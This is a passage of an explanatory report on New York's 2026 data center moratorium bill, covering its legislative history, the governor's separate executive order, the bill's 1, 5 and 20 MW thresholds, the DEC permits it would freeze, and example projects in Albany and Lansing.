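# New York's 2026 data center moratorium bill and what it provides

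## How the bill came about and where it stands

Both houses of the New York Legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June 2026. The bill would bar the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) from approving new data centers of 20 megawatts or more for one year, and would require the department to write a statewide report on how data centers affect the environment. It would also set lasting rules on the facilities' utility rates, power sources, labor and spending in the communities where they locate. As of early December 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill, so it is not law. The pause now in force in New York comes from an executive order she issued in July.

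### Data centers and the power they use

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store information and run software for people elsewhere. Email, online banking and streamed films depend on them. The industry calls the biggest ones "hyperscale". These house thousands of servers and need massive amounts of energy, plus a steady supply of water for cooling, according to Anthony Izaguirre of the Associated Press in ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026).

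Artificial intelligence has pushed up demand for data centers because training and using a model both take so much computing. To train a model, a developer runs thousands of specialized chips together for weeks or months. Once the model is in use, answering each question takes more computing, and a popular system handles questions around the clock. The chips draw far more power than the processors in an ordinary office server, and nearly all of that power ends up as heat, which is why data centers need cooling water. State Senator Kristen Gonzalez, the bill's sponsor in the Senate, tied it to AI from the start. Her announcement of 2 June, the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill* (2026), cites "an unprecedented demand for new hyperscale data centers".

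A megawatt (MW) is one million watts and measures how fast a facility uses electricity at a given moment. Megawatt-hours measure the total used over time. A 20 MW data center running at full capacity uses 20 megawatt-hours in an hour and about 175,000 in a year.

For a household comparison, Assemblymember Anna Kelles, one of the legislators behind the bill, gave a useful one in a newsletter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in August. Data centers then waiting to connect to the state's grid came to more than 12 gigawatts (12,000 MW), which she put at almost double the use of every household in New York. Kelles is an advocate, but the comparison holds up. The state has roughly 7.7 million households, and a typical one buys around 600 kilowatt-hours a month, an average draw of about 0.8 kilowatts. Together they draw a little over 6,000 MW. By the same arithmetic, 1 MW matches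 the average use of about 1,200 New York homes, and 20 MW, the size at which the bill's freeze begins, matches about 24,000. (This compares a data center's peak with a household's average, so it somewhat overstates any facility that runs below its maximum.)

Two months earlier, Gonzalez gave a lower count of the waiting projects, 28 large data centers totaling 9,682 MW, in the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (2026). They average about 346 MW, some 17 times the bill's threshold. Developers will probably not build all of them, since holding a place in line costs far less than building a data center and companies often apply at several sites before choosing one. The same release puts data centers at 4% of the country's "energy demand", on track to triple within three years. That 4% is best read as a share of electricity, since data centers'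 share of all energy, including vehicle fuel and heating, is a good deal smaller.

### Who decides what

New York has no single "data center permit". A developer deals with several bodies, and the bill gives work to three of them.

DEC issues the state's environmental permits, such as those for air pollution from backup generators or for taking large volumes of water. It is the only agency whose approvals the freeze would stop.

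The Public Service Commission (PSC), staffed by the Department of Public Service, regulates utilities. Under existing law, which the New York State Assembly's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) reprints and amends, electric, gas and private water companies cannot lawfully charge a rate until they have filed it and the PSC has approved it. Because of this power, the PSC rather than DEC would handle the parts of the bill about who pays for new power lines and pipes.

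The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) is a nonprofit company that runs the state's high-voltage grid and wholesale electricity markets. It studies whether the grid can serve very large new customers, and the "queue" in Kelles's and Gonzalez's figures is the list of projects awaiting the results. NYISO is federally regulated, so the bill calls it the "federally designated bulk system operator". DEC would have to consult NYISO when writing the statewide report.

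Cities, towns and villages still make zoning and other local land-use decisions. A project could therefore need both local approval and DEC permits, and getting one would not guarantee the other.

### Five bills become one

State budget negotiations ran long and left about a week for everything else, Kelles wrote in her New York State Assembly newsletter, so legislators combined the language of five earlier data center bills into one. Three were her own (A10141, A9086 and A10852), including a moratorium. The rules meant to protect other customers from data centers' costs came from A9039, the Accountability of Costs for Data Centers Act, by Assemblymember Didi Barrett, who chairs the energy committee. The program of benefits for host communities came from Assemblymember Yudelka Tapia's A9297. Kelles could not trace the labor provisions to any of the five bills.

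The merger was also a compromise. Advocates had wanted a three-year ban, and Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie presented the one-year version as the middle ground, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). He called the result "more of an omnibus bill", meaning one that combines many measures.

Gonzalez and Barrett introduced the package on Monday 1 June, according to *New York lawmakers plan to OK one-year data center moratorium* (French, 2026). The Assembly version, A11560, names the Committee on Rules as its introducer, "at request of" Barrett, Kelles, Tapia and Deborah Glick, as is routine for Assembly bills that arrive late in a session. Gonzalez sponsored the Senate version, S10642, and LegiScan's *NY S10642* (2026) lists ten other senators alongside her. On Tuesday Heastie told reporters that the Assembly intended to pass the bill and that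 lawmakers had been talking to Hochul's office about it, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction*. Both houses voted on Thursday, which was close to the fastest schedule possible without the governor's help. The state constitution requires a bill to be on legislators' desks for three legislative days before they vote, unless the governor certifies that an immediate vote is necessary.

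Newsday reported that Democratic leaders said they had to act because local governments and residents felt overwhelmed by the growth in data centers. Gonzalez argued that large technology companies had been "writing their own rules" with little accountability for local effects. Bloomberg Government noted that Democrats also acknowledged they needed to answer voters' concerns about data centers before the November election, even while state leaders were promoting the industry's economic benefits.

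Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium* reported two objections to the bill. Ken Pokalsky, vice president of the Business Council of New York State, criticized its "expansive and unworkable mandates" and predicted significant economic harm. Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, whose members have trained for years to build and maintain data centers, worried about construction jobs lost during the 12-month freeze but had no objection to the rest of the bill. In any later bargaining, shortening the freeze would ease Nadeau's concern but leave most of the mandates in place, and trimming the mandates would not help pipefitters waiting for the freeze to end.

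### The votes on 4 June

New York legislators usually introduce a proposal as two identical bills, one in each house. Both houses must pass the same numbered bill before it can go to the governor, so when the second house takes up the proposal, it replaces its own version with the one sent by the first.

According to PRIA's legislative tracker page, *Enacts the responsible data center development act*, the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee received A11560 on 1 June and sent it to the Rules Committee on 3 June. On 4 June the Assembly passed it and delivered it to the Senate, which substituted it for S10642, passed it and returned it to the Assembly. The bill that Hochul can sign is therefore A11560, though it is still commonly called S10642. Gonzalez's release on the passage misprints the Senate number once as S.10462.

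The better figure for the Senate vote is 43–17. TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* gives that count, and it matches the roll call that PRIA reproduces for 4 June. Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* gives 44–16. PRIA labels its roll call a "House" vote, but this must be a mistake, because a total of 60 votes fits the 63-seat Senate and not the 150-seat Assembly. Best Law Firms reports the Assembly vote as 102–39, and no conflicting count has appeared.

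The vote was largely along party lines, according to Newsday. One of the 34 Assembly cosponsors on PRIA's list, Anil Beephan Jr., is a Republican.

### How a passed bill becomes law in New York

The governor's time to act on a bill starts when the Legislature formally delivers it to her, which can be months after both houses pass it. By custom, the Legislature consults her staff and spreads deliveries over the rest of the year so that her lawyers have time to review the bills. Hughes (2026) reported in September, in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, that legislators had passed more than 750 bills during the 2026 session. It is not unusual in New York for a bill passed in June to remain unsigned in December.

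The state constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill delivered while the Legislature is in session. If the Assembly delivered A11560 on Monday 7 December, she would have until Friday 18 December, and if she neither signed nor vetoed it by then, it would become law without her signature. Once the Legislature has adjourned for good, the governor has 30 days from the adjournment to approve a bill, and if she does not, it dies (a pocket veto). In recent years the two houses have usually stayed formally in session until late December, so the ten-day rule covers most bills that reach the governor before then.

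The Legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of the members of each house, or 42 senators and 100 Assembly members. The bill's 43 votes in the Senate and 102 in the Assembly would be enough, but the margins are thin, and it is much easier for legislators to vote for a bill than to overrule a governor of their own party. Overrides are rare in New York. The two houses would also have to return and vote before their current terms end on 31 December.

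Instead of simply signing or vetoing the bill, Hochul could agree to sign it in return for changes, as New York governors often do. These changes are called chapter amendments because each new law becomes a numbered "chapter" of that year's laws. The governor's lawyers and the bill's sponsors first agree on the changes. The governor then signs the bill as it passed, since she cannot edit its text, and the Legislature passes a second bill with the changes early in the next session.

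Hochul and the sponsors could, for example, agree to raise the freeze's threshold from 20 MW to 50 MW, the size at which her own order applies. She might then sign the bill in December, and the Legislature might pass the amendment in February. Because the bill takes effect immediately on becoming law, DEC would have to apply the 20 MW threshold until the amendment took effect. A 30 MW data center would be subject to the freeze at first and exempt later. No court would force the Legislature to keep its side of the agreement, but legislators generally do because they will need the governor's signature again.

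### From the July order to December

On 14 July, Hochul signed Executive Order 62, which pauses certain DEC permits for data centers of 50 MW or more. Hughes (2026), in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*, described the order as a decision to act on her own after the Legislature had passed its bill.

The coverage made the governor's executive order easy to confuse with the bill. CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* is about the order, but most readers associate "enacts" with legislation, and the Legislature had passed a one-year moratorium less than six weeks before. Hochul did not sign the Responsible Data Center Development Act in July. Her order instructed agencies under her control, which she can do without a vote, and it neither approved nor vetoed the bill.

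In September, Hughes put the bill at the top of the list of measures still awaiting Hochul's decision. Hochul won re-election in November, so she will still be governor if the decision slips into January. After the election, *Gov Hochul*, a campaign letter from the climate coalition NY Renews, named the bill as one of three that "await your pen". Gonzalez was still pressing for broader rules that month, according to *Gonzalez renews data center bill push* (2026), a report from the Finger Lakes, where residents were debating proposed projects.

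The most recent evidence dates from 2 December, when supporters planned to rally with Gonzalez outside Hochul's Manhattan office. *Gov. Hochul*, the rally notice from the advocacy group Climate Families NY, welcomes the July order as a major victory but accuses the governor of rushing the environmental review that would end the pause. It asks her to sign the bill because it requires a more rigorous study. The notice is good evidence that Hochul had not yet signed, because the organizers had Gonzalez as their guest and were unlikely to ask for a signature she had already given.

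*New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026), published the same day, described the legislation as "making its way to the governor's desk". The wording suggests that the Legislature had not yet delivered the bill, in which case even the ten-day clock had not started.

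## Which facilities count as large data centers

Under section 31-0101 of the bill, a facility would count as a large data center if it has dealings with a utility, uses at least 1 MW for computing and has a peak demand of at least 20 MW. The later sections on rates, renewable power and labor use the same section's definitions, so they affect more than the moratorium. No court or agency has applied the definitions yet, so any conclusion about a borderline facility rests on the text alone.

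### The utility test

Under the definition printed by the New York State Senate, a facility meets the utility test if it receives, has applied for or has requested electric, gas or water service from a utility company or a municipality. It also meets the test if it has "otherwise caused" the utility or municipality an expense connected with providing that service. The definition has to cover planned projects because the moratorium is on new construction. A planned facility with a pending service request to National Grid meets the test, and one whose developer's inquiries have led the local utility to pay for an engineering study probably does too.

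A site with no utility service seems to fall outside the definition. Suppose a company plans a 100 MW campus that runs on its own gas turbines, buys fuel directly from an interstate pipeline and cools its servers with water from its own wells. If the company has never asked a utility for service or caused one to incur any expense, the campus is not a "data center" under the bill and the freeze would not apply. DEC would still have to decide on its air and water permits under existing law. This is a strange result, because a campus that burns gas on site pollutes the air around it more than one that draws power from the grid. But the gap is narrow. A single connection to the village water main, even one that supplied only the bathrooms, would make the whole campus a data center. And if a separate company owned the turbines and sold the power to the campus, that company might itself be an "electric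 corporation" under the Public Service Law.

It is also debatable whether the New York Power Authority, a state-owned supplier that the PSC mostly does not regulate, is an "electric corporation" or a "municipality". Electric service counts only if it comes from one of these. NYSRC (2026), a July report to the council that sets reliability rules for New York's grid, reprints NYISO's list of large projects seeking a connection. It lists the Power Authority as the utility for 13 of the 53 projects, which account for 6,003 MW of the 13,949 MW total. Most of these 13 would probably pass the test anyway by taking water from a town or gas from a regulated company.

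### What counts as computing

The facility must also have a peak demand of 1 MW or more "that is used for" computing infrastructure, data processing, web hosting, streaming support, or related services that the PSC defines. The 1 MW minimum excludes the server room of a typical office or school. The PSC could add services to the list but could not lower the minimum.

The list has exceptions for manufacturing, software publishing and streaming distribution. Its wording closely follows the federal industry classification, which puts computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting firms under a single code. In that system, the exceptions for software and streaming only move a business to a different code, because software publishers and streaming services like Netflix each have their own. The bill uses the same wording to classify buildings, which it fits less well.

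Manufacturing is the easiest exception to apply. It covers Micron's planned factories near Syracuse because they will make memory chips rather than do computing, even though the second factory alone accounts for 576 MW in NYISO's queue. Under the software exception, a company does not become a web host just because customers download its programs. For streaming, the bill separates support, such as storing and delivering video for other companies, from distribution, which is running the channel or subscription service itself.

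The software and streaming exceptions may exempt very little. Each one limits only its own item on the list, so a streaming company's 25 MW server hall is still "computing infrastructure" even if it is not "streaming support". The company would argue that this reading leaves the exception without effect, which courts try to avoid, but the state's reading fits the plain wording better.

The bill never mentions cryptocurrency, but a 30 MW mine with grid service would count as a large data center. A mine is a building full of specialized computers that repeat one kind of calculation in the hope of winning newly issued coins. It sells no computing to customers, which might keep it out of "data processing services", but "computing infrastructure" has no such limit. Leaving mines out would also have left out much of what New York already has. According to NYISO MMU's *2025 State of the Market Report*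 (2026), from the grid operator's independent market monitor, about 500 MW of large loads entered service in the state over the past decade, and they were primarily cryptocurrency mines. (A "load" is anything that draws power from the grid.)

The bill exempts a facility "used for research purposes" if a "public research institution" owns most of it, operates it or otherwise controls it. A 25 MW supercomputer that the State University of New York runs for its own scientists would therefore not count as a large data center. The rules that start at 1 MW and 5 MW would not apply to it either, because an exempt facility is not a data center of any size under the bill.

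The same machine at Columbia, a private university, would count as a large data center. Empire AI, a state-backed consortium with its computers at the University at Buffalo, includes both public and private universities, so its status would depend on who operates or controls the facility. The bill also sets no minimum share of research use, so it is unclear whether a public university would keep the exemption if it rented half its machine to a bank.

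### The 1, 5 and 20 MW thresholds

The bill attaches different rules to three sizes of data center:

| Peak demand | Rules that start at this size |
| --- | --- |
| 1 MW | Energy-efficiency goals; inclusion in the statewide environmental impact report |
| 5 MW | Renewable-power requirements; labor standards for construction |
| 20 MW | The freeze; public hearings before permits; separate utility rates; benefits for host communities |

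The bill defines a large data center as one with a peak demand of "twenty megawatts or more". Gonzalez's New York State Senate release on the bill's passage incorrectly gives the threshold as "over 20 Megawatts", as does Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk*. Rudin and Shparber (2026) give it correctly in *New York Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor's Signature*. The difference affects only projects of exactly 20 MW. Two of the 53 projects on NYISO's list are that size, although neither appears to be a data center. The release also has the efficiency goals starting at 5 MW, but the bill calls for goals for every data center, which means those of 1 MW or more.

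The 20 MW test also has a drafting problem, because it does not repeat the words "used for". Suppose a hospital campus has a total peak demand of 22 MW, of which its servers use 1.5 MW. Under a literal reading, the campus is a data center because it is a combination of facilities under one owner that uses more than 1 MW for computing, and it is a large one because its peak demand is over 20 MW. The Legislature does not seem to have intended to freeze permits for hospitals. DEC could avoid the problem by treating only the server building as the facility, or by counting only the power used for computing, but the bill should have made this explicit.

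### How separate buildings add up

The definition covers a "combination of facilities under common ownership or control at the same site". If one company owns two 12 MW buildings on one site, they count together as a large data center with a peak demand of about 24 MW. The relevant figure is their joint peak, which would be lower than 24 MW if the buildings reached their maximum demand at different hours. Data centers tend to run around the clock, so this difference would rarely matter unless the total was very close to the threshold.

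If the same two buildings had unrelated owners, they would count as two data centers of 12 MW each, even if they shared a fence and a substation. Neither would be large, so the freeze would not apply to them, but both would still be big enough for the rules that start at 5 MW.

A company could not get around this by putting each building in its own subsidiary. The bill defines control as the power, "direct or indirect", to direct an entity's management and policies, whether through voting stock, a contract or other means. A parent company has that power over its subsidiaries. The case could be argued either way if one cloud company rents and runs both buildings but unrelated landlords own them. The definition is about control of an entity, and a lease gives the tenant control of a building but not of the landlord's business. However, the tenant controls everything inside both buildings that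 makes them data centers.

Many commercial data centers have one owner and dozens of tenants, such as banks and hospitals that rent space for their own servers. The earlier moratorium bill explicitly covered both single-occupant and multi-occupant sites (DLA Piper, 2026). The combined bill dropped that language, but the result is probably the same, since whoever owns the building owns the facility no matter how many customers rent space in it.

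The bill does not define "same site." Federal air-pollution rules, which DEC already works with, use a test of whether properties under common control are "contiguous or adjacent," and DEC might well apply it to two buildings on opposite sides of a road. If a developer builds in phases, applying for one 15 MW hall and planning a second 15 MW hall for later, the data center is only 15 MW unless DEC counts the planned hall. The site clearly reaches 30 MW once the developer applies for the second hall.

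None of this changes the outcome for the projects now on NYISO's list, because the smallest is already 20 MW. The adding-up rule matters for smaller buildings and for developers who might redesign a project to stay under the threshold.

### What "peak demand" means

The bill does not define peak demand. It could mean the power a developer has requested from the utility, the most the installed equipment could draw, or the highest metered demand, which utilities usually measure as the highest average over 15 or 30 minutes.

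Whether a facility counts as a large data center can depend on how its power demand is measured. Suppose a developer requests 30 MW to leave room for growth, installs equipment that can draw 24 MW, and never uses more than 17 MW in the first year. The facility is large based on the requested power or the equipment's capacity, but not based on its metered use.

For the freeze, the 20 MW threshold has to refer to forecast demand, because DEC must decide on permits before a data center starts using electricity. Kelles's August newsletter, from the New York State Assembly, describes the freeze as covering data centers with a "projected peak electric demand" of 20 MW or more. The word "projected" is not in the bill, and a court would give limited weight to one legislator's summary written two months after the vote, but it is a sensible reading. It still leaves open whose projection DEC should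 use, and what happens if a developer forecasts 19 MW and later reaches 23 MW.

The rest of the bill does not make clear whether "peak demand" means actual use or capacity. The renewable-power section uses "peak load" and the labor section uses "peak demand capacity". Lawyers often presume that different words in a law have different meanings, so the word "capacity" in the labor section could suggest that "peak demand" alone means actual use. A likelier explanation for the varied wording is that the drafters hurriedly assembled the bill from several others. Hochul's order is clearer. Linklaters (2026) quotes it as applying to data centers that "consume or can consume" 50 MW or more, which includes facilities that could draw that much power but use less.

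Cooling and on-site power can also affect whether a project meets the bill's threshold, which applies to the data center as a whole. Developers often advertise only the power available to the servers. A project with 16 MW of servers that needs another 30% for cooling and other equipment has a peak demand of 20.8 MW. On-site generation can make demand look smaller. A 30 MW data center that generates half its own power might show a peak of only 15 MW at the utility's meter. Since the definition is about demand "used for" computing, the better reading is that all 30 MW count, wherever the power comes from.

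A 30 MW cryptocurrency mine would still count as a large data center if it promised to shut down on hot afternoons, when the whole grid is under strain. Shutting down then would reduce the mine's contribution to the state's peak, but its own peak would still be 30 MW. NYISO MMU also warns that a mine that agrees to switch off at peak times might later convert to a less flexible use without anyone studying the effect on the grid.

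### How many projects are waiting

NYISO's queue is the best public list of what developers want to build, but it covers all large loads, which NYISO says include data centers, chip plants and traditional manufacturing. As of 31 May 2026, the queue had 53 projects totaling 13,949 MW, according to NYSRC, up from 29 projects and nearly 6,055 MW in July 2025.

Much of the difference among published counts is due to their dates. *Hochul moves to make data centers pay for grid upgrades* (2026) reports state officials' figures for January, which were 48 projects and more than 11,000 MW. Bisnow reported 51 projects and 12,670 MW for May. The end-of-May list had two more projects and 1,280 MW more than the previous month's, which accounts for the gap between Bisnow's figures and the later ones.

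The data center totals also seem to be mislabeled. Hochul's July order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests as of May, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026). But the New York Public Service Commission's *Interconnection Reforms for Large Loads* (2026) gave 11.9 gigawatts in February for all "future large load projects". The order's figure looks like that February total, which covers everything in the queue, including factories. Kelles's figure of more than 12 gigawatts is mislabeled in the same way, so her comparison with the state's households holds for the whole queue but overstates data center demand.

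Gonzalez's figures of 28 data centers and 9,682 MW are a better estimate for data centers alone. The names on NYISO's list allow a rough check. Twenty-six of the 53 projects belong to a known mining company or have names that suggest a data center, such as "data", "digital" or "compute". They total 6,878 MW. Two very large proposals in the north of the state, St. Lawrence Infrastructure 1 and 2, have names that don't indicate their use. Adding them gives 28 projects and 9,673 MW, within 9 MW of Gonzalez's total. The match may be partly luck, and other vaguely named projects could be data centers too, but her figure is about what remains without the factories and other industrial sites. Food & Water Watch's *NY State Legislators and Advocates Demand AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026) gives similar round numbers of more than 30 data centers and about 10,000 MW.

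Very little of the load on the list lies between the bill's threshold and the governor's. Seven projects are at least 20 MW but under 50 MW, and together they come to 207 MW, or 1.5% of the total. Not all of them are data centers. One is a state health department laboratory in Albany and another is an upgrade at a GE Vernova site near Schenectady. Three, of 22, 30 and 30 MW, are in or around Orangeburg in Rockland County, an established data center location, and are the likeliest to be affected. The names of the last two, in Albany and Saratoga counties, do not reveal what they are. (Five more projects are exactly 50 MW.)

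The list probably misses some mid-sized data centers. NYISO MMU notes that a project connecting to local lines has to go through NYISO's process only if it is over 80 MW, while the cutoff for the main transmission system is 10 MW. A 30 MW data center on a local line could be well along in planning without appearing in the queue. The count of seven therefore covers only listed projects in this range, and nobody has published a full count.

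The large total is also a poor guide to what will exist in a few years. Only one of the 51 projects in Bisnow's count was under construction. When the queue held about 6,055 MW, NYISO's forecasters expected 2,500 to 4,000 MW of it to be on the grid by 2035.

### The dispute over the 20 MW threshold

Opponents argue that a bill presented as a response to giant AI data centers would also stop ordinary commercial ones. The law firm Cuddy & Feder writes that a 20 MW threshold covers mid-sized facilities that serve every kind of industry, while hyperscale AI sites are typically 100 MW or more. A 2025 report by legislative researchers for the Connecticut General Assembly similarly describes "hyperscale" as an industry term for data centers above 100 MW with at least 5,000 servers. Graham Coates, an energy lawyer at Holland & Knight, told Bisnow that 20 MW was "a pretty low bar" that would probably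 cover nearly every new data center.

Business groups had made the broader case in May against the earlier three-year moratorium, which had the same threshold. The Capital Region Chamber's *Memo in Opposition to S9144 A10141 data center moratorium* (2026) points out that data centers also support telemedicine, online shopping, financial services and government. The signers included the Data Center Coalition and National Grid, which have an obvious interest, but the point is correct, because banks and hospitals have to keep their records on computers.

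The sponsors do not appear to have answered this objection directly. The closest reply is in Gonzalez's 2 June New York State Senate release, which acknowledges that data centers play a growing role in the economy and that "most centers do not pose the same strain" on the grid as hyperscale ones. That is a good reason to have a threshold, but it does not explain why it should be 20 MW. If anything, it favors a higher one, since a 25 MW facility is not hyperscale by the industry's usual definition.

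The effects on neighbors give supporters a stronger argument. Alliance for Green Economy's *Governor Hochul Signs First In Nation Pause on Data Center Permits* welcomed the July order but urged Hochul to sign the bill as well because it "protects more communities". A 30 MW data center, which the industry considers mid-sized, can still expose neighbors to noisy cooling equipment and rows of diesel generators. Ordinary corporate data centers have also drawn complaints about public money. Reinvent Albany's *Support for Bill Banning Data Center Subsidies* objects to $77 million in local subsidies for a JPMorgan data center in Orangeburg that was to create one job.

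The choice between 20 and 50 MW looks minor for the grid, judging by the projects NYISO lists. It matters more to the companies that build mid-sized data centers and to the towns where they want to build them. A lower threshold also makes the freeze harder to avoid. A developer could trim a 60 MW project to 49 MW and keep most of its capacity, but cutting it to 19 MW would mean giving up about two-thirds.

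## Which permits would stop and which projects are exempt

Section 31-0103 of the bill, as printed by the New York State Senate, would stop DEC for one year from granting large data centers permits, certificates, registrations, licenses or any "other form of approval". DEC could still change or renew approvals it had already issued, and the freeze would not apply to large data centers "commencing construction" on or before the effective date.

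Barclay Damon's *New York Establishes First-in-the-Nation Statewide Moratorium on Data Center Permits* (2026) describes the freeze as covering "all permits" from DEC. The freeze would also stop DEC from issuing registrations, which can involve little more than filing a form and paying a fee.

How much the freeze would delay a project depends on what the project needs from DEC. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) similarly says that the effect of the governor's order depends largely on a project's "permitting pathway".

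### The DEC approvals a large data center needs

These are the approvals that a large data center is most likely to need:

| DEC approval | What triggers it |
| --- | --- |
| Construction stormwater permit | Disturbing an acre or more of ground |
| Air registration or permit | Emissions above set levels from backup generators or an on-site power plant |
| Fuel storage registration | Tanks that can hold more than 1,100 gallons of petroleum in total |
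| Water withdrawal permit | Equipment able to take 100,000 gallons or more a day from a lake, river or well |
| Wastewater discharge permit | Releasing wastewater, such as used cooling water, into a lake, a river or the ground |
| Wetlands permit | Building, filling or clearing in a state-protected wetland or, usually, within 100 feet of one |
| Water quality certification | Needing a federal permit to fill a wetland or stream |

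The stormwater permit matters most for timing, because a developer needs it before breaking ground. DEC has written one general permit for construction sites across the state. A developer applies for coverage under it, and DEC confirms the coverage by letter. The freeze probably covers this letter, because it extends to any "other form of approval". A developer could make a weak argument that the letter is not a new approval, since the general permit already exists. If that argument succeeded, a project that initially needed no other DEC approval could start construction during the freeze.

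Almost any large data center with diesel backup would need the fuel registration. A 2,500-kilowatt generator, a common size, burns about 175 gallons an hour at full power, so 1,100 gallons would run one for about six hours.

DEC generally exempts an emergency generator from air permits if it runs no more than 500 hours a year, but a site's generators can still need a permit because of their combined emissions. A new 2,500-kilowatt emergency generator that runs for 500 hours a year at the federal emissions limit emits nearly 9 tons of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. A data center with 100 MW of backup power needs 40 of these generators, which could emit about 350 tons a year. In most of upstate New York, a facility that could emit 100 tons a year needs a full federal operating permit, which DEC issues. In and around New York City, including Rockland County, the threshold is 25 tons,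 or about three generators. Developers usually avoid needing the federal permit by accepting a limit on running hours, but DEC has to write that limit into a state permit, which the freeze would also stop.

A large data center could be built without any DEC approval, but such a project would be unusual. Suppose a company installs 25 MW of servers in an empty factory, connects to city water and sewers, and uses a few gas-fired emergency generators for backup. It disturbs no ground, stores no diesel and stays below the air thresholds. The freeze would not stop this project because it would not need DEC's approval.

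### What would continue during the freeze

During the freeze, DEC could still accept and review applications, ask for more information and hold hearings. A developer could therefore spend the year getting an application ready for a decision. The governor's order is stricter on this point because it pauses DEC's review of incomplete applications, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

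A pending application is not exempt from the bill's freeze, even if DEC has already declared it complete. The freeze could therefore conflict with the deadlines in New York's permit-processing law, which the bill does not suspend. DEC normally has 90 days to decide on a complete application for a major project if no hearing is necessary. If DEC misses the deadline, the applicant can demand a decision, and for many permits the application counts as approved if DEC does not respond within five working days. DEC would presumably ask applicants to agree to an extension and reject the applications of those who refused, since a rejection would not violate the freeze.

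The federal Clean Water Act creates a similar problem for water quality certifications. If a state does not act on a request within a year, the federal permit can go ahead without the state's certification. If DEC held a request for the length of the freeze, it could lose its power over the project's effects on wetlands. Here too, the safer course would be to deny the request and let the developer reapply later.

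The bill is "not a blanket freeze" and would leave other state, local and federal approvals alone, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor’s Approval*. A town could still rezone land and issue building permits, NYISO could finish its grid studies, and the PSC could continue to decide cases about utility service. In February, the PSC opened one such case on how large customers connect to the grid and who pays, according to Hirschfeld (2026), in *New York State Legislature Passes Bill to Examine Data Center Impacts*.

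An earlier New York proposal was much broader. It would have stopped all new state and local permits for siting, building or starting to operate a data center, according to JD Supra's *New York Proposes Moratorium On Data Center Permits*. The 25 MW project in the empty factory would have had to wait because it would still need a building permit.

The freeze might also not cover some DEC permits for work that serves a data center. The bill bars approvals issued "to" a large data center, while its separate hearing rule covers approvals "for" one. Suppose a project needs a new power line through a wetland. The freeze applies if the data center's owner builds the line, but it does not seem to apply if the utility does, because DEC then issues the wetlands permit to the utility. The same reasoning might allow an independent company to get an air permit for a gas plant next door that sells all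 its power to the data center. A court might reject this as a way around the law, but the wording gives developers a reasonable argument.

### Kenwood, in Albany

EKG Group wants to build a technology campus on the 76-acre Kenwood site in Albany. The $570 million project includes a 500,000-square-foot data center, according to The Real Deal's *NYC developer in hot pursuit of Albany data center* (2026). WAMC's *Data center regs advance as opposition to Albany site grows* (2026) put the site's power needs at 180 MW. An editorial in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports that EKG asked NYISO for up to 180 MW in November 2025 but now says the data center could use 100 MW. Both figures are far above the 20 MW threshold.

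*Kenwood data center developers try to assuage community concerns* (Ashley, 2026) reports that the developers had filed no formal applications by August and did not yet know how many megawatts the project would use. The DEC approvals below are therefore inferences from the project's size and what data centers usually need.

| Approval | Who decides | During the freeze |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zoning changes | City of Albany | Continues |
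| Site plan and building permits | City of Albany | Continues |
| Grid connection | NYISO and the local utility | Continues |
| City water and sewer connections | Local authorities | Continues |
| Construction stormwater permit | DEC | Stops |
| Air permit for backup generators | DEC | Stops |
| Fuel storage registration | DEC | Stops |
| Wetlands or stream approvals, if needed | DEC | Stops |

The project would almost certainly need a stormwater permit. A 500,000-square-foot building covers about 11 acres if it has one story and more than 2 acres if it has five, before counting roads and parking. Diesel backup for 100 MW would require an air permit and a fuel registration. The developers have promised not to use large amounts of water, and they will not need their own withdrawal permit if they buy water from the city.

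The freeze could also delay the rest of the campus, which might include laboratories, offices and as many as 300 apartments. Read literally, the bill's rule for combining commonly owned facilities would make the apartments part of the large data center while EKG owned both, so DEC could not issue a stormwater permit for them either. EKG could probably avoid this by selling the apartment site to an unrelated builder.

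The freeze might not delay Kenwood at all. The site needs at least two changes to the city's zoning rules, and the city council has been working on its own data center rules. The latest obstacle is the owner's millions in unpaid taxes, which could hold up the project (Ashley, 2026, *Proposed Albany data center could be held up by millions in unpaid taxes*). If the developers need a year or more to resolve these issues, the freeze could end before they are ready for a DEC permit.

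### Changing or renewing an existing permit

The first exemption covers "the modification, renewal, reissuance, or recertification" of any approval DEC has already issued. It sets no limit on how large the change can be. This could matter for a proposed data center in Lansing, on the shore of Cayuga Lake north of Ithaca.

TeraWulf, a data center developer based in Maryland, wants to build at a retired coal plant there. The project's reported size has varied. Cayuga Operating Company, which owns the site, listed it as 138 MW in its *Full Environmental Assessment Form* (2025), a questionnaire prepared for the town's review. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Hochul Signs Moratorium on Data Center Permitting* (2026) gives 400 MW, and *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026), a September report from the Finger Lakes, gives 150 MW. The project would be a large data center under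 the bill at any of these sizes.

The site already has one relevant DEC approval. On 13 April, DEC gave Cayuga Operating Company a permit to take up to 1,008,000 gallons of lake water a day until April 2031 for "system maintenance, sump pumping, and dust control", according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *TeraWulf Affiliate Approved to Draw 1 Million Gallons Per Day* (2026). The limit is what the company's 700-gallon-a-minute pump would draw if it ran all day.

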